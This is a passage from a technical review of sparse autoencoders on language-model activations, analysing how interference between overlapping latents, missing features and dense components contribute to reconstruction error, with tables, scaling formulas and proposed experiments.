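- If the readout and decoder directions are identical and there is no offset, the SAE can make latents that fire together perpendicular. Costa and Tolooshams prove that when two latents are active, a small enough training step reduces any overlap between them, unless their contributions are identical. Latents that never fire together can keep overlapping.
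- An offset can cancel the average cross-talk a latent receives when it is active. It can't cancel the variation from one input to the next.
- A gain, which multiplies all of a latent's readings by one number, can correct the strength on average. If a latent has an average strength of 1 and receives 0.25 of cross-talk on average, the right gain is 1/1.25, or 0.8.
- A separate readout direction can be perpendicular to the latents that usually fire alongside latent i, even if the decoder directions overlap. For any one set of linearly independent latents there is an encoder with no cross-talk at all. Different sets need different encoders, though, and the SAE has only one.

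They tested these options on Pythia-160M, a small open language model with d = 768, by training SAEs with 16,384 latents and about 40 active per token. They used TopK, JumpReLU and two relatives of TopK. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens, and Matryoshka also requires smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by themselves. The FVU on held-out text was:

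| Encoder | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same directions as decoder, no offset | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.100 |
| Plus offset | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.091 | 0.086 |
| Plus gain | 0.091 | 0.092 | 0.096 | 0.087 |
| Plus offset and gain | 0.085 | 0.084 | 0.090 | 0.085 |
| Separate directions, no offset | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.088 | 0.083 |

For TopK, an offset alone removes about 27% of the error, and separate directions remove about 30%. The learned offsets closely matched the values the identity predicts from the average cross-talk. Much of the cross-talk between these latents is therefore systematic, since random overlaps would make the average cross-talk close to zero and leave little for an offset to cancel.

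The 30% reflects more than interference, because an offset also affects which latents fire and each SAE learned its own dictionary. Each figure in the table also comes from a single training run. Still, the 30% gives some idea of how much error a crude encoder adds. Ordinary SAEs already have separate directions and usually an offset, so their error, about 8% here, is what remains after these corrections. The best four encoders of each type differ by at most 0.009, so further adjustments to a one-pass encoder seem unlikely to help much.

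Costa and Tolooshams also measured how far the strengths were from a least-squares fit for the latents that had fired. This code-optimality gap is the average length of the vector of dot products between r and the active latents. It fell during training but stayed above zero. These SAEs therefore assign some wrong strengths, as we would expect from interference, although any other source of wrong strengths would also produce a gap.

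### Interference among latents

Cross-talk between two latents matters only when both are active. Costa and Tolooshams therefore define the effective interference between two latents as a product of three factors:

effective interference = overlap × how often both are active × average product of their strengths when both are active

Two latents with an overlap of 0.5 have no effective interference if they never fire together. If two latents have an overlap of 0.1 and fire together on 1% of tokens, and the product of their strengths averages 1 when they do, their effective interference is 0.001. It is also 0.001 if they fire together on only 0.01% of tokens but the product averages 100.

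The reconstruction's average squared length, or energy, equals the sum of the latents' separate energies plus the effective interference of every ordered pair. Interference is constructive when this term is positive, because the two latents point in similar directions and reinforce each other, and destructive when it is negative, because they partly cancel.

In the Pythia SAEs with separate encoder directions, the constructive and destructive terms totaled 40–50% of the reconstruction's energy, counting both as positive. After cancellation, the net was 15–25%. The total is unremarkable, because forty equally strong latents with random directions in 768 dimensions would give about 110%, and uneven strengths would lower that figure. The net is more informative, because random overlaps would average out to about zero. SAEs from a separate public collection, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia,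 also had substantial effective interference, generally more than the SAEs above.

A positive net value could mean that the language model gives related features similar directions, as in the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained. It could also come from false activations. A false latent passes the cutoff because its overlaps with the active features add up to a positive number, so it always contributes constructive interference.

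All of this is interference between latents, which can't be read as interference between the model's true features. If an SAE splits one feature into two similar latents that fire together, they will have high effective interference even though only one feature is present. Costa and Tolooshams say that their measure doesn't describe interactions among true concepts. Their training runs also show that latents are only loosely tied to anything fixed in the model. When they trained the same TopK SAE from different random seeds, only about 31% of latents had a counterpart with cosine similarity above 0.7, although the overall pattern of interference was stable.

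The 40–50% isn't a share of the reconstruction error either, because an SAE with overlapping latents and exactly the right strengths would have plenty of effective interference and no error. Researchers have to change the encoder to find out how much error it causes.

### Keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder

Inference-time optimisation freezes the decoder, discards the encoder and searches for a good sparse code separately for each activation. Its use on SAEs goes back to Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024). The method helps on synthetic data. O'Neill and colleagues generated activations from 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time, and gave every method the true dictionary. They scored each method by how well its feature strengths correlated with the true ones. An encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10%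 higher than the standard SAE encoder, and optimising each input separately scored highest. But this space is very crowded, with a ratio of active features to dimensions (s/d) of 0.375, which in Gemma 2 2B would mean 864 features active at once.

Engels and colleagues ran the test on a real language model, using Gemma Scope SAEs of several sizes from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, each with an L0 of about 60. They searched for latents with gradient pursuit, which picks them one at a time, like orthogonal matching pursuit, but adjusts their strengths in the direction that reduces the error fastest instead of refitting them exactly. For each activation, they limited the search to the number of latents the original encoder had used, so any reduction in error couldn't come from using more latents.

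Gradient pursuit lowered the total FVU by only 3 to 5% and barely changed the nonlinear error, the part that a linear map of the activation can't predict. Engels and colleagues suggest that the search mostly repaired "easy" errors such as shrinkage. One would expect better inference to reduce the nonlinear error in particular, because an encoder that switches the wrong latents on and off makes errors that depend nonlinearly on the activation.

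The result is strong evidence against the idea that the SAE has roughly the right latents and that most of its error arises because the encoder estimates their activations inaccurately. It is still compatible with mild interference. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, so if 60 features are active and the encoder picks the right latents, the random-direction formula gives an error of 1.7% of the activation's squared length. If the 3 to 5% is a relative reduction, an SAE that leaves 25% of the variance unexplained would improve to about 24%. We should expect roughly this gain, about one percentage point, if inaccurate strengths are a real but small part of the error.

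### What the test can't exclude

Gradient pursuit is greedy, so it can miss the best code even when the dictionary is perfect. Suppose the activation is the sum of two perpendicular latents, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the dictionary also contains a third latent, (0.6, 0.6, 0.53). The true latents each have a reading of 1 and the third has a reading of 1.2, so a greedy search picks the third first. If the search is limited to two latents, about 22% of the activation's squared length remains unexplained even after an exact refit, whereas the two true latents would have explained all of it. This matters most when s is large and false latents often have high readings, which is also when interference is worst.

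The limit on the number of latents is a second problem. If 400 features are active and the search may use only 60 latents, no search can find the true code. Even if the original encoder had heavy interference, the replacement would barely improve on it because it can't represent the other 340 features. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about interference if s is far above L0.

A lower error doesn't always mean better inference, either. A search over 16,384 latents can find 60 that partly fit almost any vector by chance. A rough calculation suggests that the best 60 random latents would explain more than 10% of the squared length of a random vector in 3,584 dimensions. Part of any improvement may come from fitting noise or a dense component in this way.

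The test's most serious limitation is that the dictionary's directions were learned together with the encoder that the test removes. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that one-pass recovery is guaranteed only when the directions overlap little, and they argue that one-pass encoders push the dictionary towards such directions. If the true features overlap more than that, interference has distorted the dictionary during training, and replacing the encoder afterwards can't undo this.

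Their alternative is an SAE that uses matching pursuit as its encoder during training. Matching pursuit doesn't refit earlier strengths as orthogonal matching pursuit does, but its error still can't grow from one step to the next. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, this SAE learned a dictionary with more overlap than one-pass SAEs did, but the latents it used on any one image overlapped less. With 10 active latents per image, its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of the one-pass SAEs levelled off. So, at least on MNIST, an encoder's limits can produce an error floor that extra latents don't remove. The floor that Gao and colleagues extrapolated for GPT-4 might have a similar cause, though nobody has shown this.

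In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), the same researchers applied the method to four vision models, where it explained more variance than one-pass SAEs at every comparable level of sparsity. When they raised the number of active latents after training, matching pursuit's error kept falling, but TopK's reconstructions could get worse. We would expect TopK's result if the extra latents' strengths partly duplicate what is already in the reconstruction. The researchers suggest that some dark matter may consist of features that the encoder can read only after subtracting others.

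Evidence from language models for training with a better encoder is more limited. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,896 latents on GPT-2 Small. The standard encoder left a normalised error of 0.061 with about 36 active latents. An encoder with a hidden layer reduced the error by about a tenth, to 0.055, with about 31 active latents. A full sparse-coding method left an error of 0.070, but the comparison isn't fair because it used only about 19 active latents and they hadn't optimised it.

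Freezing the dictionary probably understates how much error interference causes, because it ignores how interference affected what the SAE learned. Training a new dictionary can overstate it, because the new SAE may be better for other reasons. The gains so far range from 3 to 5% with a frozen dictionary to about a fifth in Vompa's experiment on CLIP, and none comes close to removing the error.

A wrong dictionary can also cause errors that look like interference. *From Flat to Hierarchical* tests SAEs on synthetic data in which a child feature can be active only when its parent is. In one version, all the true directions were perpendicular, so the features did not interfere with each other. Standard ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs still merged part of the parent's direction into the child's latent. They identified the right active latents but underestimated the parent's strength whenever a child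 was active. In a language model, where nobody knows the true directions, this error would look just like one caused by interference.

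## Whether the error grows with the number of active features

If interference causes much of the reconstruction error, inputs with more active features should lose a larger share of their activation's squared length. Testing this requires one fixed SAE and a set of inputs that differ in s, the number of active features. Most published plots instead compare SAEs with different L0 on the same inputs, so s doesn't vary.

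### More latents or more features

Reconstruction error can fall as L0 rises even while interference grows. Suppose 60 equally strong features are active in Gemma 2 2B, and an encoder with the right dictionary keeps a random 20 of them. The 40 dropped features account for 67% of the activation's squared length, and interference in the strengths of the 20 kept features adds about 0.9%. If the encoder keeps 40 features instead, the dropped ones account for only 33%, so the total error falls by about half even though the interference roughly doubles, to about 1.7%.

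Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran this kind of sweep in *SynthSAEBench*, using data where s is known. Their synthetic activations contain 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average, and the features have correlations and hierarchies like those expected in a language model. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and varied L0 from 15 to 45 while keeping the data the same. At the lowest L0, the SAEs used fewer than half as many latents as there were active features, and at the highest they used more latents than there were active features.

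Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs using matching pursuit reconstructed the activations well but did poorly at finding the true features. They conclude that these SAEs lower the error by using overlaps between features, without learning the features themselves. This could also explain some of matching pursuit's advantage on real activations, which is a reason for caution about the gains from better encoders.

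The L0 at which an SAE works best may not reveal s, because the best L0 can depend on what is measured. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic comparison by Chanin in which the L0 that best recovered the true directions differed from the L0 that best matched when features fire. Setting L0 to the true average doesn't guarantee good reconstruction either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) set L0 to the true average of 20 active features in a test with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE still left about a third of the variance unexplained. With the right dictionary and the right latents, the random-direction formula gives an error of 24%, or 12% with a common scaling factor. Inaccurate strengths alone are therefore unlikely to explain the whole third, and these SAEs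 had learned almost none of the true directions.

The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features in that test. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%, yet all four explained about 71% of the variance.

### What theory predicts

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, study a toy network that compresses n features into d dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each feature is active with probability p, and its strength can be positive or negative. Instead of applying a ReLU, the decoder raises each reading to an odd power q. With q = 3, a correct reading of 1 stays at 1, while a stray reading of 0.3 shrinks to 0.027.

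They ask how much squared error the best such network can remove, compared with a network that always outputs zero. A network without superposition removes an amount proportional to pd, because it can store only d features. With superposition and more than d^q features, the amount removed lies, up to constant factors, between

min(p·d^q, d·p^(1/q)) and min(p·d^q, d)

The upper limit of d requires a further condition on the distribution of strengths, which a Gaussian satisfies.

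When p is below about 1/d^q, the two bounds agree. The network then does about as well as if it had d^q separate dimensions, so with d = 10 and q = 3 it can store on the order of a thousand features instead of ten. The limit comes from cross-talk. If one feature is active at strength 1, each of the others gets a stray reading of about 1/√10, or 0.32. Cubing reduces this to 0.032, which gives a squared error of 0.001. Over a thousand features, the squared errors add up to 1, as large as the signal.

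At p = 1/1,000, however, only about one of those thousand stored features is active at a time. At p = 1/100, about ten are active, and the bounds widen to about 2 and 10, ignoring constants. Simulations with d = 10 and d = 15 agreed with the theory for very sparse features but didn't settle what happens at higher p. Language models probably have between one and d active features, a range the theorem doesn't resolve. Beyond this range, the amount removed can't exceed a constant times d, so the share of the input the network recovers must fall as more features become active.

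These bounds don't directly predict SAE error. They apply to a network that can rearrange its features for each value of p, whereas an SAE has to work with the arrangement the language model has learned. They also limit errors in feature strengths, whereas SAE reconstruction error is measured in activation space.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses SAEs with a ReLU and no offsets, for features that share dimensions in opposite pairs or regular polygons. In this setting, an SAE that uses the true feature directions in both its encoder and decoder minimises the reconstruction error, but it can still recover the features incorrectly.

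In one of their examples, the first feature has its own dimension and the other two point in opposite directions along a second. If the strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE gives strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The estimate for the strongest feature is 80% too low, and the third feature is missed. The reconstruction is still (0.5, 0.2), so it has no error. In another example, the three features form a triangle and have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE gives 0.3, 0 and 0, and the reconstruction loses a quarter of the activation's squared length. Interference distorts the estimated strengths in both examples, but it causes reconstruction error only in the triangle.

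Cui and colleagues prove that such an SAE recovers the features exactly in the limit where each feature is almost never active, so that features almost never occur together. The proof also requires all overlaps to be zero or negative. Random directions don't meet this condition because about half of their overlaps are positive.

They conclude that completely separating features is mathematically impossible at realistic sparsity. This seems too strong. The theorem guarantees success in an extreme case, and the examples show that failure is possible in other cases, but neither establishes how often an SAE fails with 60 active features in 2,304 dimensions. Compressed sensing guarantees exact recovery with many active features for suitable directions, although it needs a better decoder than this one.

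### Scaling laws and the floor

Gao and colleagues made the most systematic measurements of how error depends on the size and budget of an SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4 with many combinations of m latents and k active latents, and fitted the formula

FVU = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and it shrinks faster when k is larger. Doubling the number of latents lowers it by about 11% at k = 32 and 14% at k = 128. The second term, which doesn't contain m, is the floor. These are the formula's predictions for SAEs trained until their error stops falling:

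| Latents | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 42% | 37% | 34% |
| About 1 million | 36% | 31% | 28% |
| About 16 million | 30% | 26% | 23% |
| Unlimited (the floor) | 20% | 19% | 18% |

The bottom row is an extrapolation, and Gao and colleagues didn't have enough compute to train their 16-million-latent SAE to that point. The formula also applies only when k is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d.

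The floor depends only weakly on k, falling by about 6% each time k doubles. It therefore can't consist mainly of equally strong features that the SAE drops because k is too small. If 200 such features were active, raising k from 32 to 128 would reduce the share dropped from 84% to 36%. A long tail of progressively weaker features could produce a slow decline like the one in the table, and so could a part of the activation that isn't sparse.

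Gao and colleagues suspect that activations contain some unstructured noise. To test how such noise behaves, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian data with 768 dimensions. The error scaled as the number of latents to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have a similar dimension. Error from a noise component would therefore fall so slowly that it would be very hard to distinguish from a constant floor.

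Interference could produce a floor too, because the share lost to inaccurate strengths, about s/d, doesn't depend on the number of latents. The fitted curve can't show whether the floor comes from interference or noise, because Gao and colleagues compared only SAEs with the same s.

They also found that, for a fixed k, larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error. Larger models may have more features active at once, as the interference explanation would require. But they probably also have more features in total, which would leave more for the dictionary to learn, and they usually have more dimensions, which would reduce interference.

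Gao and colleagues kept a trained SAE's weights fixed and raised k, the number of latents it may use. The error kept falling slightly past the training value of k, then rose substantially. The error could follow a similar pattern in the vision-model tests in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. Cross-talk from latents that are already active could again be the cause.

Gao and colleagues interpret the result as overfitting to the training value of k. Training with both k and 4k active features removed the problem while keeping a one-pass encoder, but slightly raised the error at k. So overlapping features don't make the problem unavoidable, even if cross-talk helps to cause it.

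### Nonlinear error and interference between latents

Engels and colleagues isolated the nonlinear error, the part of the reconstruction error that a linear map of the activation can't predict. In middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, this error was about the same for small and large dictionaries with the same L0 (the average number of active features), and it fell as L0 rose. In the other layers they examined, it also fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, though they had few SAEs to compare there.

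A constant error across dictionary sizes fits interference in the strengths, since s/d doesn't depend on m. Interference doesn't explain as easily why the error falls as L0 rises, because s didn't change. The limit on how many latents can be active may be part of the cause, as it can create nonlinear error even when latents don't overlap. Suppose two latents are perpendicular and the encoder keeps only the stronger one. There is no error when either latent is active alone, so a linear map that predicts those cases correctly must also predict zero error for any combination of the two. But the encoder loses the weaker latent whenever both are active.

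Interference between latents doesn't simply grow with L0 either. Costa and Tolooshams trained TopK SAEs with different values of k and different dictionary sizes. The chance that a given pair of latents fired together was close to k(k − 1)/(m(m − 1)), where m counts only the latents in use. Doubling k from 20 to 40 therefore makes each pair fire together about four times as often. But the average product of their activation strengths fell, and the overlaps between latents also shrank in most versions of the encoder. The net effective interference, which combines all three factors, had no consistent trend.

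This is reasonable for SAEs trained on the same activations. An SAE with a larger k divides the same vector among more latents, so each contributes less. Training can also adjust the directions to suit the larger k. A trained SAE can't make either adjustment when it receives an unusually complicated input.

A small error at a given k is also poor evidence about s. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the representations of many models and cited the small residuals as support for their assumption that each input has few attributes. But Korznikov and colleagues found that baseline SAEs, with parts fixed or restricted at random values, still explained about 79% of the variance in language-model activations, compared with 85% for fully trained SAEs. A large dictionary gives an SAE many ways to approximate a vector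 with a few latents, whether or not the model built that vector from a few features.

Bangachev and colleagues also assume that features overlap by much less than 1/k, which keeps interference small. At k = 128, the overlap would have to be much less than 0.008, but two random directions in Gemma 2 2B typically overlap by 0.02.

### Comparing inputs with the same SAE

Comparing different inputs under one SAE is closer to the right test, but it still requires an estimate of s for each input. The number of latents that fire is a poor substitute, because it is always k for a TopK SAE and depends on more than s for a JumpReLU SAE.

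The number of active latents is a flawed estimate of s because it also depends on the length of the activation. In the earlier example of an encoder for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents, a cutoff of 0.5 and 60 active features of strength 1, about 16 false latents pass the cutoff. If every active feature becomes 20% stronger, the cross-talk does too, and the number of false latents rises to about 80. The count of active latents then goes from about 76 to about 140 and the error increases, although s is still 60. A researcher who used the count to estimate s would wrongly attribute the increase in error to additional features.

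Missing features have the opposite effect. If a passage activates 60 features and the dictionary contains only 20 of them, few latents may fire and the error will be large. The correlation between error and the number of active latents could therefore be positive, negative or close to zero, whatever the true effect of s. Dividing the squared error by the activation's squared length removes the simplest effect of length, but it doesn't correct for false latents or missing features.

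Engels and colleagues tried to predict the size of the error on each token for SAEs with 131,072 latents and an L0 of about 60 across the layers of Gemma 2 9B. The number of active latents was a much poorer predictor than a linear function of the full activation, especially in later layers. The activation's length, the token's identity and the model's loss on the token were also much poorer predictors. In GPT-2 Small, the number of active latents also correlates only weakly with how much more a spliced reconstruction harms the model than a random error of the same size.

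These weak relationships are evidence against the simple rule that each extra latent adds a fixed amount of error, but they are much less informative about interference. Engels and colleagues tested each quantity separately, so we can't tell from their results whether the number of latents would predict the error better after accounting for the activation's length. They also excluded the first 200 tokens of each context because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, and this may have removed some of the natural variation in s.

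Gao and colleagues found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct. They suggest that the residual stream contains more features later in a context, which is plausible because a later token has more preceding text to draw on. They scaled every activation to the same norm before training, so larger activations can't explain the trend. This is probably the closest published measurement to error rising with the number of active features in a real language model.

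But position also changes other things. Later tokens may have more specialised features, such as ones that track a particular character or argument, and a dictionary is more likely to lack those. If missing features became more common later in the text, the share of error would rise even without interference. The contexts were also only 64 tokens long.

### Experiments that change sparsity

In a recent synthetic study, Cui and colleagues compressed 200 features into 20 dimensions and trained SAEs with 200 latents on the compressed data. They varied sparsity, the probability that each feature is absent, from 0 to 1. As sparsity increased, fewer features activated the same latent on average, as their theory predicts.

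Most of this range is far from what anyone expects in a language model. Even when each feature is absent 90% of the time, an average of 20 are active in 20 dimensions, so s/d is 1. The probability of absence must reach 99.5% before the average falls to one active feature. The SAEs also learned from data at the sparsity level being tested, so the results combine the difficulty of learning a dictionary with the difficulty of using it.

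*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) varies the number of dimensions, d, instead. It uses SynthSAEBench data with 16,384 features, SAEs with 4,096 latents, and values of d from 256 to 1,536. If an average of s = 34 features are active, as in the standard benchmark, s/d ranges from about 13% down to 2%. This range is more realistic, but each value of d needs new feature directions and a new SAE, so this experiment also mixes the effects of learning and inference. Because the SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as there are features, some of the error must also come from missing features.

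### An experiment that would isolate the effect

SynthSAEBench provides most of what a cleaner experiment would need, because its users can set how often each feature fires. Researchers would first give an SAE the true directions of all 16,384 features and train only its encoder. Because the dictionary would be complete and correct, any reconstruction error would come from the feature strengths the encoder estimates. Correlations and hierarchy should be off at first so that features fire independently.

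The researcher would then freeze the SAE and test it on inputs with exactly 17, 34, 68 or 136 active features. With 768 dimensions, the random-direction formula predicts that an encoder that picks the right latents and reads each strength separately will lose about 2%, 5%, 10% and 21% of the squared length. A trained encoder could do better by shrinking the strengths, or worse by picking the wrong latents. The SAE should use a threshold rather than a fixed k, so that it can activate more latents when more features are active.

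Each test should run twice, once with the same average strength per feature and once with the strengths scaled so that all activations have the same length. If the share of error rises with the number of active features in both versions, activation length can't be the whole explanation. A separate control would use 768 perpendicular features, one for each dimension. These can't interfere, so any remaining rise in error must come from how the encoder handles inputs with many active features.

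An encoder trained on about 34 active features might also fail at 136 because it has never seen such inputs. Retraining the encoder at each value of s, with the dictionary still fixed, would measure how much this contributes to the error. Refitting the strengths of the chosen latents by least squares would distinguish error caused by inaccurate strengths from error caused by choosing the wrong latents. The researcher could then remove known features from the dictionary or add noise to the activations, and check whether the share of error responds differently to s.

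Random directions may still be a poor model of a real network. Engels and colleagues found in one synthetic test that sums of random vectors behaved differently from SAE reconstructions. They therefore used reconstructions as inputs with known features and passed them through the SAE a second time. The same method could vary the number of active features while using realistic directions. A researcher could keep a quarter or half of the latents that fire on a real token, or combine the latents from two tokens, and then scale the resulting vectors to equal length before running the SAE again.

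This version would also test whether interference in real networks is mostly harmful. The encoder's offsets are tuned to the interference from latents that normally occur together, and randomly removing latents breaks up those combinations. If that interference usually helps the encoder, the share of error could increase when s falls. Combining two unrelated tokens would raise s but also break up the usual combinations, so the comparison should include single tokens that naturally activate the same number of latents.

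## How much of the error a linear map can predict

Nobody can count the active features in a trained language model, but an SAE's error on an activation is easy to compute and check for patterns. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector and most of the variation in the error's size, so the error is not just random noise. But most interference would end up in the part that a linear function can't predict, so the result is only indirect evidence about interference.

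### Three regressions

Engels and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs from Gemma Scope and from Llama Scope, a similar public collection. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each and dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted each regression on 150,000 of these and scored it on the other 97,000. The activations have fewer than 5,000 dimensions, so 150,000 examples should prevent overfitting. The score is R², the share of the target's variance that the prediction explains. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one that does no better than guessing the average.

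One regression predicts the size of the error. It looks for a single vector a such that, up to a constant,

a·x ≈ ‖x − x̂‖²

Engels and colleagues report an R² between 0.70 and 0.95, with lower scores in the first few and last few layers. The error's size was generally less predictable for SAEs with more latents or a lower L0.

Another regression predicts the error vector itself. It looks for a matrix B such that

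Bx ≈ x − x̂

Here R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and fell as the dictionary or L0 grew. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% too short, but B does more than correct for this shrinkage. If that were all it did, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the actual similarity was about 0.5.

"About half" is a loose summary because the R² for the error vector is an average over its d coordinates. Shi and colleagues point out that this average can differ from the share of the total error explained. Suppose the error has two coordinates, with variances of 9 and 1, and B explains 20% of the first and 80% of the second. The average R² is 0.5, but B explains only 26% of the total variance.

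The third regression compares two SAEs of different sizes, using a single number c:

‖error of the larger SAE‖² ≈ c · ‖error of the smaller SAE‖²

For SAEs with an L0 of about 60 on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, one SAE's error on a token could be predicted well from another's, though less well when the two differed more in size. Larger SAEs mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Interference could explain this, because a token with many active features would be hard for a dictionary of any size to reconstruct. But a token with several very rare features or a strong dense component would also be hard to reconstruct.

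### Splitting the error in two

The vector regression divides the error into two parts:

linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = (x − x̂) − Bx

The nonlinear FVU is the share of the activation's variance that remains unexplained after adding Bx to the reconstruction. In middle layers, it is nearly constant across dictionary sizes. Engels and colleagues also found this pattern on individual tokens, where the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew while the nonlinear error stayed about the same.

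Some rough numbers help here. Shi and colleagues quote the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to the total error on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 m^(−0.317)

This gives a total error of 31% of the variance with 16,384 latents and 22% with about a million. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, the linear and nonlinear errors were roughly equal, so the nonlinear error was about 16% of the variance. If the nonlinear error stays at that level, the linear error falls from about 16% to about 6% over this range. A linear error of about 3% would remain even with unlimited latents, though that figure is a long extrapolation.

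The name "nonlinear error" is easy to misread. Leaving out constants, we can write the reconstruction as

x̂ = Ax + u

where A is the best linear approximation to the SAE and u is what that approximation misses. The error is then (I − A)x − u, where I is the identity matrix. The first term is the linear error, so the nonlinear error is exactly −u. In other words, it is the nonlinear part of the SAE's own output with the sign reversed.

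This error can therefore exist even if the language model has no nonlinear features. A perfect SAE would have no nonlinear error, because x̂ = x is linear, and neither would a purely linear autoencoder, however bad its reconstructions. Engels and colleagues found that the reconstruction linearly predicts about 50% of the variance in the nonlinear error, but they warn that this figure may be misleading because one is partly a function of the other.

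### A model of what the error contains

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues assume that only some of an activation is a sparse sum of features:

x = Σ fᵢwᵢ + Dense(x)

Dense(x) could be Gaussian noise, nonlinear features or anything else that doesn't fit in a low-dimensional linear subspace. They also assume that an SAE learns the m most common features, but with slightly wrong strengths f̂ᵢ and directions ŵᵢ. The error then has three sources:

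x − x̂ = Σ fᵢwᵢ over the unlearned features + Dense(x) + Introduced(x)

Introduced(x) = Σ (fᵢwᵢ − f̂ᵢŵᵢ) over the learned features

Introduced error includes the encoder's interference mistakes, along with shrinkage and badly learned directions.

They conjecture that the linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and the dense component, while the nonlinear error is mostly introduced. Introduced error comes from the encoder, which isn't linear. Unlearned features are part of the activation, and a linear map can recover them if they occupy directions that the learned features don't use. For example, if the learned features use only the first 2,000 coordinates and the unlearned features use only the others, a matrix that zeroes the first 2,000 recovers the unlearned part exactly.

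The separation gets worse when the two groups share directions. Suppose that, along some direction, the missing part of the activation has a variance of 1 and the rest has an independent variance of 9. The best linear prediction of the missing part is a tenth of the activation along that direction, which explains only 10% of the missing part's variance. The other 90% counts as nonlinear error, even if the encoder made no mistakes.

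The nonlinear error can therefore be much larger than the introduced error. It is at best an upper limit, and only if a linear map can't predict any of the introduced error. Engels and colleagues assume this, and acknowledge that if they are wrong, they will underestimate the introduced error and overestimate the dense component. The assumption can't be exactly right, because uniform shrinkage is introduced error that a linear map can predict.

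### Why the size of the error is predictable

Sparse features make it possible for a linear function to predict the squared length of the error so well, even though the squared length is quadratic. Suppose the error is a sum of unlearned features fᵢwᵢ, whose unit directions wᵢ are perpendicular to each other and to everything else in the activation x. Its squared length is Σ fᵢ². If we choose a = Σ bᵢwᵢ, the prediction is a·x = Σ bᵢfᵢ.

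If each feature is either off or on at a fixed strength tᵢ, we can set bᵢ = tᵢ. Every active feature then contributes tᵢ² to both sums and every inactive feature contributes zero, so the prediction is exact.

When strengths vary, the prediction is approximate but can still be good. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, Engels and colleagues give a correlation of 0.73, but this looks like an arithmetic slip, because their formula gives 0.90, or an R² of 0.82. For rarely active features whose strengths follow an exponential distribution when they are on, R² is about 0.75, whatever their average strengths. So the measured range of 0.70 to 0.95 is about what we would expect from sparse, nearly perpendicular features.

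Engels and colleagues checked this explanation on SAE reconstructions, which are sparse sums of known directions. They fitted a vector to predict each reconstruction's squared length from the reconstruction. The vector's dot product with each latent's direction was approximately that latent's average strength, as the explanation requires.

Crowding should make the prediction worse, because a has only d adjustable numbers, too few to set the readings of n features independently. With n independent, equally common on/off features in random directions, the best linear prediction of the activation's squared length has an R² of only about d/n. For 16,384 features in Gemma 2 2B, that is 0.14. Yet when Engels and colleagues applied the test to whole activations, the prediction was almost perfect. They find this reassuring for the view that activations are sums of many one-dimensional features. It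 is also evidence against the simplest random-direction model, in which all features are equally common.

Such a high score is also possible if a few common features, or even a single direction, account for most of the variation, because the prediction then needs only those. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, holds 78% of the variance in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and 70% in Gemma 2 9B. They trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions on a few tokens. If this component takes mostly two values, its square is nearly a linear function of it, whatever the other features do. In Llama 3.1 8B, the component's share drops from 97% to 3% without the first token, which Engels and colleagues had excluded.

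Interference could also produce an error whose size is easy to predict. In the random-direction model, an encoder that picks the right latents but misjudges their strengths has a squared error of about s²/d when every active feature has strength 1. Over a modest range of s, this is nearly linear. If a linear function of the activation can predict s, it can also predict the expected interference. A high R² for the error's size is therefore not evidence against interference.

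### Tests on the two parts

If the linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and the nonlinear error doesn't, the two should behave differently. Engels and colleagues repeated the size regression on each part for 329 SAEs and found that the size of the nonlinear error was noticeably harder to predict from the activation than the size of the linear error. They take this as a sign that the nonlinear error is not a sparse sum of linear features.

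They also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, which they chose because the two parts were about equal. After about 100 million tokens of training, the SAE for the linear error had an FVU of 0.54, and the SAE for the nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59.

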